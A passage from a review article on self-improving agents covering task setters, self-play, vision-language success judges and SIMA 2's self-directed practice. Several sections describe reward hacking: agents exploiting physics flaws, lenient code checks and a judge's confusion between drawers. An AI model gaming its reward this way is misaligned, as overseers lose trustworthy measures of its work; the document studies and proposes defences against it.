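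Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *OMNI*. They started from the problem that an agent can make learning progress on endless trivial variations. If "collect seven pieces of wood" also went from 30% to 45%, it would get as much practice as the campfire. OMNI first gives each task a weight based on learning progress. It then gives a language model a description of the world, a list of what the agent does well and some worked examples, and the model predicts which of the other tasks people would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the weight of each task predicted to be boring by 0.001. The campfire would keep its weight of 0.15, and the seven pieces of wood would drop to 0.00015.

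The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The researchers counted 15 of its tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that they treated as impossible. They considered a task learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
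| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 of 15 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 of 15 | 52% |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 of 15 | 78% |

The agent with the interest filter also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with 46, though it rarely practised them. Presumably an agent that can collect wood and make good tools doesn't need separate practice at collecting seven pieces of wood.

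GPT-3 did almost as well as an oracle that knew which tasks the researchers had labelled interesting, so it could recognise repetition. In further tests it also recognised synonyms and tasks made by joining two others. These results are weaker evidence that a model can judge what is worth learning when nobody has labelled the tasks.

In a simulated kitchen, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write both the tasks and the code to check for success. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't pick up the apple or find the bread. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. Agents trained this way learned more tasks than agents that used learning progress to choose among randomly generated tasks.

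### What later task setters changed

GPT-4 sometimes told Voyager's agent to make a copper sword, an item that Minecraft didn't have until 2025. A model trained on text about iron and gold swords can easily propose a copper one. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having its agent, which operates software and has no body, explore before it is given any task. A language model then writes tasks based on what the agent found, and takes a reference solution from the recorded actions. Another agent replays the solution to confirm that it works. In Voyager's version of Minecraft, this kind of exploration would never produce a copper sword, so the language model would not set the task of making one.

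A model that proposes tasks may repeat something the agent did months ago, because a long-running system accumulates more past tasks than the model can read at once. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) compares each new task with the most similar ones in its archive and asks a model whether the new one is still interesting. One reason the paper gives for this check is that models are often better at evaluating proposals than at producing good ones. OMNI-EPIC also writes code for the environment in which the agent will practise, and later systems have extended this approach to generate whole worlds.

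Some recent goal-setting systems have returned to measuring the agent's performance. In *The Trinity* (2026), one AI component builds small practice worlds and another tries them with a fixed setup. The system keeps a world only if performance falls within a predefined middle range, and otherwise adjusts its difficulty. This is a cruder version of p(1 − p), and it guards against a language model's poor estimates of what is hard for the agent.

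Nachkov and colleagues argue for training language models to set goals. Developers train these models to solve well-defined problems in a single run, but choosing a problem of the right difficulty and remembering what is worth building on are different skills. The researchers expect reinforcement learning to improve them, as it has improved mathematical reasoning.

### Opponents as a source of tasks

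An agent can also get new tasks from an opponent that keeps improving. The best-known example is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019). Two teams of simulated agents played in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a reward when the seekers couldn't see any of them, and seekers earned one when they could see at least one hider. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move.

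At first the seekers chased the hiders. The hiders then learned to block the doorways with boxes, and the seekers learned to push a ramp against the wall and climb over. The hiders responded by taking the ramps into their shelter before the seekers could reach them. Next, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers called "box surfing". In the last stage, the hiders locked every box and ramp in place during the preparation time.

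Nobody had planned for box surfing, which worked because the simulation let an agent move itself while standing on a box it was holding, and the box moved with it. In some versions of the game, hiders also learned to push ramps out of the arena through the outer walls. The reward depended only on who could see whom, so exploiting a flaw in the physics engine brought as much reward as building a shelter.

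Each new strategy gave the other team a hard problem that it could usually learn to solve, the kind that measures of learning progress and learnability are designed to identify. But the agents always had the same goal, and the opponent changed only what they had to do to achieve it. When one team finds a strategy that has no counter, new problems stop appearing.

Competition has since produced useful skills in real machines. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two small drones to race each other in simulation and then flew them in a room with no further training. The drones had separate networks of the same design, so the method is close to self-play. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with penalties for crashing and for jerky commands.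 It earned nothing for speed, overtaking or blocking.

The usual method trains one drone alone and rewards it for getting closer to the next gate. Drones trained that way finished nearly all their runs on empty tracks but none on tracks with obstacles, where a drone sometimes has to fly away from a gate to reach it. A drone trained alone with the racing reward also failed on the harder obstacle track. Only the drones trained against an opponent flew well on every track, and they won 91% of their simulated races on average.

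The drones also learned tactics. In one real race, the leading drone flew wide into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. When the opponent had crashed, the surviving drone slowed from a top speed of 9.9 metres per second to 8.7, presumably because it could no longer lose and risked only the crash penalty.

A drone trained against one opponent can be badly prepared for another. In the real races, the competitively trained drone drew all three times against a weak rival that lost to every other drone. The better drone had trained against a good opponent and had little practice with weak ones. The rival's erratic flying made it crash, twice while clearly ahead.

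There are still few examples on physical robots. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026), which moved a team game from simulation to real robots, attributes this largely to the gap between simulated and real dynamics. In simulation, researchers have begun to use competition to train basic movement as well as tactics. In an earlier study, boxing and fencing humanoids learned motor skills from reference motions before their first match, whereas *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses self-play to discover the movements themselves.

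### Agents that set tasks for other agents

In *asymmetric self-play*, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent called Alice sets tasks for another called Bob. Alice does something in the environment, and Bob must then repeat it or undo it. The longer Bob takes compared with Alice, the more reward Alice gets. Bob's task is possible because Alice has just done it or, in the version where Bob undoes it, because it is reversible. Alice's own time counts against its reward, so it does best by avoiding needlessly long tasks and setting the easiest one that Bob can't yet do.

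Regret-based design applies a similar idea to whole environments. *Regret* is the gap between the best possible result on a task and the agent's own result. Rewarding the setter for regret, rather than for the agent's failure, removes the incentive to set impossible tasks, because no agent could do better on them.

In the earlier three-task example, if the best possible agent would succeed 99% of the time at collecting wood, 90% at the campfire and 80% at the boat, the regrets are 0.03, 0.45 and 0.80. The setter therefore chooses the boat, which scored zero on both learning progress and learnability. If the boat is impossible, its regret is zero and the setter chooses the campfire. The setter can thus use regret to identify a task worth attempting before the agent has ever succeeded at it.

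Regret is hard to measure because nobody knows how well the best possible agent would do. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) describes two ways to estimate it. PAIRED trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' results. If neither agent can build a boat, the estimate for that task is zero, even if a better agent could build one. Prioritized Level Replay generates levels at random, estimates regret from the errors in the agent's predictions of its own reward, and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. As the agent improves, random generation rarely produces a level that suits it.

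The estimates used in practice may not measure regret at all. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that common approximations tracked the agent's success rate and did not correlate with regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. The researchers instead trained agents on levels with high learnability, which is one reason that the learnability measure p(1 − p) has become popular. Zhang and colleagues note that regret estimates can also favour tasks that depend on luck. If the best result so far on a coin guess is 1 and the average is 0.5, an estimate based on the difference stays at 0.5 however much the agent practises.

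Regret also becomes harder to maximise when the opponent varies along with the environment. In Samvelyan's experiments, the level and the opponent that each had the highest average regret didn't always form the pair with the highest regret. A setter that chose them separately could miss the most useful pair.

### A setter that reads the agent's code

The most detailed recent test of task setting for robots is RALLY, from *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026). It uses robot arms whose policy is a program. Bob, a coding system, writes the program and fixes it after failures. Alice, a language model, reads the program and the record of its runs, looks for a weakness and builds a simulated scene to expose it. For example, if the program locates an object only at the start, Alice can move the object halfway through the run.

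After Bob has revised the program, Alice receives the score

U = (1 − s₀) × max(0, s₁ − s₀)

where s₀ is the success rate before the revision and s₁ is the rate two rounds later. For the three tasks above, U would be 0.0005 for wood, 0.105 for the campfire and 0 for the boat. The maximum of 1 goes to a task that Bob always failed before and always does afterwards. Alice sees its past scores in its prompt, and its weights don't change.

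Unlike learnability, this approach can favour tasks the agent always fails. An agent learning by trial and error needs an occasional success to learn from, so it makes sense for it to ignore those tasks. A language model, however, can read the record of a failure, find the faulty line in the program and rewrite it. Alice therefore looks for scenes where the program fails, and the boat would be reasonable to propose if Alice could see how to fix it.

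Alice can also act as a coach that proposes related tasks for the same program to handle. In this role it prefers the failing task that seems to need the smallest change to the code. The researchers refined a program on one task, let each setter propose further practice, and tested the result on nine other tasks in each of four groups. With one of the coding systems, the average success rates were:

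| Who or what proposed the practice tasks | Success on the other tasks |
| --- | --- |
| No further practice | 13% |
| Random choice | 28% |
| A learning-progress method | 31% |
| Alice, without access to the code | 33% |
| OMNI-EPIC | 37% |
| Alice, with access to the code | 70% |

Most of the benefit came from reading the code. In the adversarial role, too, Alice raised success by 14.8 percentage points with access to the code and by 2.5 points without it. A setter that chose scenes by learnability did slightly worse than no setter. That comparison may be unfair to methods based on success rates, which were designed for agents that train on thousands of attempts, because each program practised for only 8 or 16 rounds.

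The researchers then ran the programs on a real arm. After practice with Alice in simulation, the arm succeeded in 74 of 80 trials on four new tasks, such as putting a strawberry in a box. The program that had practised without Alice failed all 80. In varied simulated scenes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Alice also outperformed the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 without Alice, by 82.6% to 71.1%, at a third of the cost.

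RALLY depends on a program that a setter can read. A vision-language-action model's policy is a neural network, so Alice would have to infer its weaknesses from its behaviour, as the version without code access did.

### Whose idea of "interesting"?

A language model learns what is interesting from what people have written. An agent that follows the model's suggestions may therefore only rediscover things people already do, which would be a poor form of open-ended learning.

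A good deal of evidence supports this objection. *VoyagerVision* (2025) notes that the prompt for Voyager's curriculum concentrates on collecting Minecraft's resources, from wood up to diamond, which is how most people play the game. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made their filter imitate human judgement, and their main test measured success against a list that people had written. When Nachkov and colleagues left a language-model agent without a task, it wrote standard programming exercises. Language models may not even capture human taste fully, since those in the goal-selection study covered a narrower range of goals than people did.

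For many uses this hardly matters. A household robot should practise what people care about, so a setter that proposes loading the dishwasher is working as intended. An agent can also learn from a task that people already know, as long as the task is new to the agent. Zhang and colleagues add that the alternatives have worked poorly. When researchers wrote their own formulas for novelty or diversity, agents tended to satisfy them with trivial variations.

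Tasks needn't come from text, which is the better reply if the aim is to discover something people haven't thought of. In hide-and-seek, the seekers discovered how to ride on boxes, which no human description of the game includes, and the hiders had to deal with it. Alice's scenes came from flaws in one particular program, which nobody writing a general list of exercises would have known about. Even so, people set the rules of hide-and-seek and gave Alice guidelines on what to vary.

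Momennejad and Raileanu propose calling a task interesting if it gives the agent an ability that it can combine with its other abilities to do new things. This definition would depend on the agent rather than on human taste. The proposal is still theoretical, and learning progress, the agent-centred measure that researchers have tested most, led agents to keep collecting different amounts of wood.

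The objection therefore seems right about OMNI and Voyager as ways to make discoveries, but much weaker about them as ways to train useful agents. How much human taste limits an agent also depends on how heavily the system penalises "boring" tasks. OMNI's factor of 0.001 nearly excludes them, because the agent must be learning a boring task a thousand times faster than an interesting one before it practises both equally. With a factor of 0.1, an agent would waste more time on repetitions, but it could also practise a task that it was learning quickly and that the language model had wrongly dismissed.

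## How does an agent judge whether it has succeeded?

An agent can't calculate its learning progress, or distinguish a learnable task from an impossible one, without a way to tell its successes from its failures. The rules of chess define a win, but no such rules define a good shelter in a survival game or a clean worktop in a kitchen.

Zhai and colleagues model the agent's world as (S, A, P), where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of available actions, and P is the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Reinforcement learning usually adds a reward function, but this formulation has none. The system's judge therefore has to produce a reward for each goal, and training will raise that reward whether or not the agent gets better at the goal.

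### Substitutes for a score

| Measure | What it can measure | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game or simulator state | Exact positions, contacts and items held | Most commercial games hide it, and a real room has none |
| On-screen text | Events that the game announces | It misses everything else, and a message can appear by luck |
| Human raters | Nearly anything visible in a video | They cost a lot and disagree with one another |
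| Checks written as code | Any condition that someone can state exactly | An attempt can meet the condition without doing the task properly |
| Similarity between image and text | Whether a picture resembles the instruction | One picture leaves out how the scene came about |
| A vision-language model watching the video | Nearly any outcome that people can see and describe | It misjudges unclear evidence, and training can exploit its errors |

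The SIMA Team used three of these methods to test their agents. In research environments, software read the game's state to check an instruction such as "lift the cube". Commercial games rarely expose their state, so the team wrote programs that look for particular words on the screen. An agent pressing keys can trigger a message by luck, so many of the newer tests require the text to stay on screen for several seconds, and some limit what the agent may do after finishing. SIMA 1 scored lower on the revised tests. For tasks that no program could easily check, people watched the videos, and each video received five independent ratings because raters don't always agree.

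A check written as code is exact, but it tests only the condition in the code. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) examined the checks in a benchmark of web-browsing tasks and corrected several that had bugs or didn't match the instructions. Even a working check could be too lenient. When the task was to buy the cheapest product of a certain type, one check passed an agent that bought the first search result without confirming that it was the cheapest.

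A model can measure how similar an image and a sentence are by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. This is quick and needs no task-specific code, but it often relies on the final image alone. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) measured how much information can be lost by looking at a single moment, using a vision-language model trained to judge robot videos. When the model saw ten frames of each attempt from unfamiliar labs, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time. This fell to 78% when it saw only the final frame of each attempt.

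Scoring video of the agent's attempt with a vision-language model is the cheapest measure of success that works for nearly any task, including one that a task setter has just created. In SIMA 2, a Gemini model scores each video from 0 to 100.

### What a small error rate does

Suppose a judge passes 90% of true successes and 10% of failures. If the agent truly succeeds in a share p of its attempts, then the share of passed attempts that are real successes is

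0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

For 1,000 attempts:

| True success rate | Real successes passed | Failures passed | Share of passes that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 90% | 810 | 10 | 99% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but the agent fails many more times on hard tasks, which gives the judge more chances to pass a failed attempt by mistake. If the agent never succeeds, every pass is false. Self-improving systems often seek out tasks near the top of this table, as RALLY's task setter does.

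The same errors distort the choice of tasks. With this judge, the agent appears to succeed at an impossible task 10% of the time. The task's estimated learnability, p(1 − p), is then 0.09 instead of zero, so the agent may keep practising it.

False passes don't always ruin learning. Suppose the judge errs at random, passing 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and the system retrains the agent to copy whatever passed. Each round then multiplies the agent's odds of success by nine (0.9/0.1). An agent that starts with a 10% success rate reaches 50% after one round, 90% after two and 99% after three.

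Suppose instead that the judge's mistakes are systematic, so that it always passes an unlit pile of wood as a campfire and rejects every other failure. If unlit piles initially make up 9% of all attempts, the judge still passes 10% of failures. After one round the agent builds a real fire half the time, as before, and an unlit pile the other half. But the judge passes all of the piles and only 90% of the fires, so the true success rate falls to 47% in the next round and 45% in the one after. We therefore learn less from a judge's overall error rate than from whether its errors favour a behaviour the agent can learn.

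### How accurate are vision-language judges?

The broadest test so far is *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), which asked 13 models to judge whether robot arms had succeeded in 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Three quarters of the failures were not staged. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

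The models judged success well when they could tell from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone fully into its hole. None scored above 60% on a set of assembly tasks. All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they started from, some slightly and some much worse.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning of one of the better models, Gemma 4. When the evidence was unclear, it tended to judge the attempt a success. In one video, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame, but the model described the apple as clearly visible inside. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help, since the model's reasoning was longer on average for wrong answers than for right ones. The researchers read only a small share of the errors, so the tendency to judge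 unclear cases as successes is a plausible but unmeasured explanation.

Newer models judge success very well in some settings but less well in others. Chen tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 268 attempts by one kind of low-cost robot arm, and their balanced accuracy was 92% to 93%. On 459 attempts from eight other combinations of lab, robot and camera, it was 74% to 79%. These models saw only four frames of each attempt and might do better with more. But Chen's own judge, which saw ten frames and had trained on the first kind of arm, showed a similar gap, scoring 95% on that arm and 78% elsewhere.

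Balanced accuracy does not show whether a judge tends to accept failures or reject successes, which matters greatly on hard tasks. Andrade and colleagues had 14 models judge about 1,300 attempts by agents that use websites and desktop software. Every model was too generous on average, which the researchers call agreement bias. GPT-5, for example, accepted 86% of successful attempts and 22% of failed ones.

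Models that judge robot video can be too strict. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on a world model for robots, reports a test of GPT-5 on 100 real robot clips, half of them successes. GPT-5 passed 66% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The prompt told it to pass an attempt only if the robot fully completed the task, which may partly explain why it rejected so many successes.

We can put these rates into the earlier formula to see what each judge's passes would be worth:

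| Judge | Successes passed | Failures passed | Real share of passes at 10% true success | At 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, robot clips | 66% | 10% | 42% | 87% |
| GPT-5, computer tasks | 86% | 22% | 30% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, computer tasks | 94% | 45% | 19% | 68% |

The strict judge misses a third of the successes, but its passes are the most reliable. The missed successes are a drawback, especially for an agent that rarely succeeds.

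Better judges seem to produce better robots. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes whose scores people had checked. RoboReward 8B, which the researchers had trained for the purpose, was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the planner that directed robots packing suitcases, had an average error of 0.91.

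They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using either a person or one of these models as the judge:

| Judge during training | Success at moving a toy onto a towel | Success at opening a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the person and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is much too large to be due to chance.

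### When training exploits the judge

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure while failing at what it was meant to capture. It can happen without the agent intending it, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including any that scores highly by mistake.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, documented a clear case with a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained the same starting policy with different judges. One was Robometer, a vision-language reward model for robots. Another was the simulator's own record of how far the correct drawer had opened. They then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table:

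| Judge during training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

With Robometer as the judge, the arm got better at opening the middle drawer but also became much more likely to open the upper drawer instead. A developer who watched only the success rate would have thought training was going well.

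Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32, because in most failures the arm achieved very little. Suppose training maximises the score minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The best policy then gives each attempt τ a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

where r(τ) is the judge's score. When β is large, so that the policy can't change much, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average for the attempts it can replace. Here 0.64 and 0.61 are both well above 0.32, so training turned fumbles into correct openings and wrong openings alike.

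This also explains why Robometer looked accurate beforehand. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, since most failures were obvious fumbles. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, close to chance.

*Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced this judge, had reported the same flaw in a smaller version of RoboReward, which often gave the highest score when a robot picked up the wrong object. Training with that version of RoboReward raised a real robot's success rate from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% for training with Robometer. So a judge can avoid a known error in one test and still make it in another.

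An agent's scores can rise during training even if it never completes the task. This happened in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), where an agent trained on a simulated nut-assembly task using only a vision-language model's scores.

### When the same model sets, attempts and judges the task

SIMA 2's task setter, agent and judge are all Gemini models. If they all misclassify an unlit pile of wood as a campfire, the setter might generate the task of building a campfire, the agent might build only the pile, and the judge might mark the task as complete. Nothing in this training loop would correct the mistake, and training would make it more common.

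The three components won't necessarily make the same errors. The agent must choose key presses in real time, whereas the judge reviews the whole video afterwards, so it can easily detect that the agent walked into a wall. The components are more likely to share errors that come from the model's misunderstandings of the task or its inability to detect something in an image.

Using different models as judges may not fully solve this problem, because their errors overlap too. Navasardyan and colleagues took the videos that at least one of two judges got wrong and measured the share that both got wrong. For GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4, the share was 29%, compared with the roughly 16% expected from their error rates if their errors were independent. For two sizes of the same Qwen model, it was 40%, compared with an expected 20% or so. Models from different companies may share errors because some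 videos are hard to judge. These figures are only weak evidence that a common origin increases the overlap.

Andrade and colleagues also found agreement bias when the judge and the agent came from different model families. The bias was worse when the judge was weak or the agent was strong, so the judge's capability may matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

A system can also separate the roles by controlling what each one sees. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for computer tasks in which the judge inspects the software directly and can't read the agent's reasoning or memory, so a confident but wrong explanation from the agent can't affect the verdict. The agent uses GLM-5.3 and the judge uses Kimi-K3. But Kimi-K3 also sets the practice tasks, so the setter and the judge could still misunderstand a task in the same way.

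### Making the judge more reliable

One simple improvement is to have the judge describe what success would look like before it sees the attempt. Andrade and colleagues gave a model only the task and the opening image for this description, then had it judge the full attempt against what it had written. With this change, GPT-5 rejected 87% of failures instead of 78%, and passed almost as many successes as before. They also used both kinds of judge to supervise a simulated robot that had to assemble a stand and hang a tool on it. The robot finished both steps in 24% of attempts without a judge, 16% with the ordinary judge and 32% with the judge that described success first. The ordinary judge helped the robot finish the first step more often, but too rarely prompted it to retry the second.

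Developers can also calibrate a judge to human preferences. The SIMA Team adjusted their judge's prompt until its scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of videos. This can correct a judge that generally scores too high or rewards the wrong things. But the team used a small set of videos, and an agent that keeps learning will eventually behave in ways that no such set contains. Calibration may also be less accurate in new places. Chen's judge outputs a probability of success, which was off by about 3 percentage points on average for the familiar robot arm and about 15 in the unfamiliar labs.

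Adding more judges of the same kind has helped less. Taking a majority vote of their three best models raised Navasardyan and colleagues' balanced accuracy from 76% to 78%, at about three times the cost. On contact-heavy assembly, the vote scored only 55%. Cropping the video to the relevant part of the scene raised the best single model's accuracy by about as much as voting did.

Physical checks supply evidence that a camera can't. For example, a force sensor can detect whether a gripper is holding anything. Four of the sources in *FailBench* include recordings of force or sound, but none of the tested judges used them. Someone also has to decide which reading counts as success for each task. This is manageable in a factory that fits the same part all day, but much harder for an agent that invents new tasks.

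In simulation, Luo and colleagues found a more general check. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, rendered the video again and had Robometer score the new version, where an arm that had opened the upper drawer appeared to have done nothing. After training with these scores, the arm succeeded in 31% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 16%, almost the same as after training with the simulator's record. The improvement carried over to the real arm. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

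People can check a judge without labelling every attempt. Luo and colleagues suggest labelling one batch of attempts by the untrained policy, then comparing the judge's average score for wrong-object failures with its average score for the attempts those failures could replace. If the failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. Their batches had 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In a block-stacking task, it flagged one of three arrangements. Training with Robometer then raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

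The method works only for kinds of failure that someone has thought to look for. Spot checks during training can catch others, and reviewers should focus on attempts that the judge passed, since the agent learns from those. If a reviewer examines n randomly chosen passes and finds no false ones, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3/n of all passes are false. Sixty videos with no false passes would put the limit at 5%. The reviewer has to repeat the check as the agent changes, because the agent may start to trigger an error in the judge that its earlier attempts did not.

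Human labels also have limits. Chen reports that one person who labelled 200 robot videos from public collections found 65 too unclear to call a success or a failure. Filming the robot with an additional camera would probably help more in these cases than having someone else review the video.

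## Can an agent improve in an unfamiliar world without human demonstrations?

In 2025, the SIMA Team connected an agent to a task setter and a judge and had it practise, without human demonstrations, in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had never played. After several rounds of practice, the agent could do things it had failed at before, such as putting out a campfire. With a person giving it instructions, it got far enough to build a shelter.

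ASKA was a *held-out environment*, a world that developers exclude from training to test how well an agent generalises. But SIMA 2 had already learned a great deal from people playing other games. According to the SIMA Team's announcement, the agent can move on to learning "exclusively through self-directed play" after learning from human demonstrations. The experiments therefore test whether an agent can improve at a game without demonstrations of that game, which is easier than improving without any demonstrations at all.

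### What SIMA 2 had already learned

SIMA 2 began as Gemini Flash-Lite, and most of its gameplay data came from people. They played in seven commercial games, including Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3, and three research environments. Some players described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person watching the screen and giving instructions while the other carried them out. The pairs' instructions led to the actions that followed, whereas a description written afterwards may not match what the player intended.

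The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a starting point, an instruction and a function that checked for success. To create the tasks, they put contractors at random points in a game and asked them to suggest things to do from there. They discarded any task that a person couldn't finish within a time limit.

The agent gained nearly all of its skill at acting from this training, since the untuned Gemini models had failed nearly all of the team's tasks. In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced players, though it remained weak at combat.

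The agent receives 720p video and plays with 96 keyboard keys and a mouse. Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University's engineering school, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode". In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Togelius called the result interesting because earlier attempts to train systems to play multiple games hadn't succeeded. Togelius was open-minded about whether the skills would carry over to robots, and said the real world is both harder and easier than video games.

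Before practicing in ASKA, SIMA 2 outperformed SIMA 1 there by more than 10 percentage points. For comparison, the team tested video game players who had never played ASKA, giving them written instructions on the controls. These players succeeded at about 32% of a sample of tasks on their first attempts. The team counted only first attempts because people worked out the game within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 needed repeated rounds of training to learn it.

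ASKA wasn't completely unfamiliar to the agent either. Its menus and many of its objects were new, but like Valheim, it is a Viking survival game in which players gather wood, craft tools and build. ASKA had also been on sale in an early version since June 2024, so Gemini may have learned some facts about it from the internet.

### The practice loop

Each round of practice has four steps:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve from its current position.
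2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. A separate Gemini model, the judge, watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success.
4. The system stores the attempt with its score, and the team trains the next version of the agent on the stored attempts.

The setter works inside the running game, so it can change the task as the situation changes. It can also use the agent's recent scores to choose tasks that exercise the agent's weaker skills. This resembles choosing tasks by learning progress, except that Gemini interprets the scores.

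The judge scores an attempt on whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. An agent that wanders around the camp before picking the berries should therefore score lower than one that walks straight to them.

### Practising a fixed list of tasks

The team first tested the loop without the task setter. People wrote a list of ASKA tasks, such as gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter and opening the menu of a workshop hut, and the agent practised them over several rounds. It scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks at the start and on all of them by the end, when its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours or more.

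An agent could score above 50 on every task and still fail some attempts, because each task's score is probably an average over several attempts. An agent that scores 90 on half its attempts and 20 on the rest would average 55 and pass, despite failing half the time.

The larger problem is that the same kind of judge supplied the training signal and measured the improvement, so part of the rise in scores could be reward hacking. The comparison with people has a similar weakness, because SIMA 2 had trained on the judge's scores and the players hadn't. A player might lose points for stopping to look at the view, for example. The result shows that the agent became very good at what the judge rewards, but not that it plays better than people.

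When the team compared SIMA 2 with SIMA 1 in ASKA, they measured success with programs that read the text on the screen. Running those programs on the agent before and after practice would have been a much better test than asking Gemini again.

Some of the improvement is surely real. Anyone can see in the team's images that the agent finds a rain collector, an object it hadn't recognised before, and puts out a campfire. But we don't know how much of the rise in the scores reflects better play.

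### Building a shelter

In the next experiment, the task setter chose what to practise. The team prompted it to focus on skills that help a player advance, namely gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building. SIMA 2 struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, which is quite unlike those in its training games. The setter gave it a lot of practice, and it eventually learned to use the menu.

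People tested the agent by instructing it through the part of ASKA's technology tree that leads to summoning the first villager. A technology tree is the sequence of things a player must make before the game allows more advanced ones. The agent got much further than SIMA 2 had without the practice, and built a shelter within an hour.

This is the best evidence that the loop works, because the game itself determines whether a player has built a shelter. An agent that had only learned to satisfy the judge wouldn't have the materials to build one.

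People contributed in two ways, however. They wrote the prompt that told the setter what kind of progress to aim for, so the system chose its exercises but not their purpose. They also gave the instructions during the test, so it measured whether the agent could carry out each step, not whether it knew which step came next. An instructor can help an agent without meaning to, for example by rewording an instruction after a failure. Researchers could easily rule this out by giving every agent the same fixed instructions, or by using instructors who don't know which agent they are directing.

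### From city streets to the countryside

The third experiment used Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind that generates a scene from a text description or an image and updates it as the agent moves. The team let SIMA 2 practise in photorealistic urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. They then tested it in natural scenes, on tasks such as reaching a red mushroom.

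Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tasks in natural scenes, where the agent hadn't practised. The gains in natural scenes matter more because the agent couldn't have made them by memorising the layout of urban scenes.

These scores also came from Gemini. That is probably less of a problem here than in ASKA, since the tasks were mainly navigation and a video usually shows whether the agent reached the mushroom. But the focus on navigation also means we can learn little from the experiment about crafting, fighting or using tools. Although the city and the countryside look very different, Genie 3 generated both and SIMA 2 used the same controls in both. Some of the improvement may come from getting used to how Genie's scenes respond to key presses, which would be less useful elsewhere.

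The SIMA Team calls this the first preliminary working example of an agent learning within a universal world model. "Preliminary" seems right, because the result comes from a single split between two kinds of scene.

### A similar loop that made an agent worse

Other researchers have tried a loop like SIMA 2's and measured the result independently. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used ten Game Boy games from five series. An agent could practise in the first game of each series, without demonstrations or a score from the game. The researchers then gave it 50 tasks in each of the ten games, such as activating a switch with a bomb, and used code to check the screen for success.

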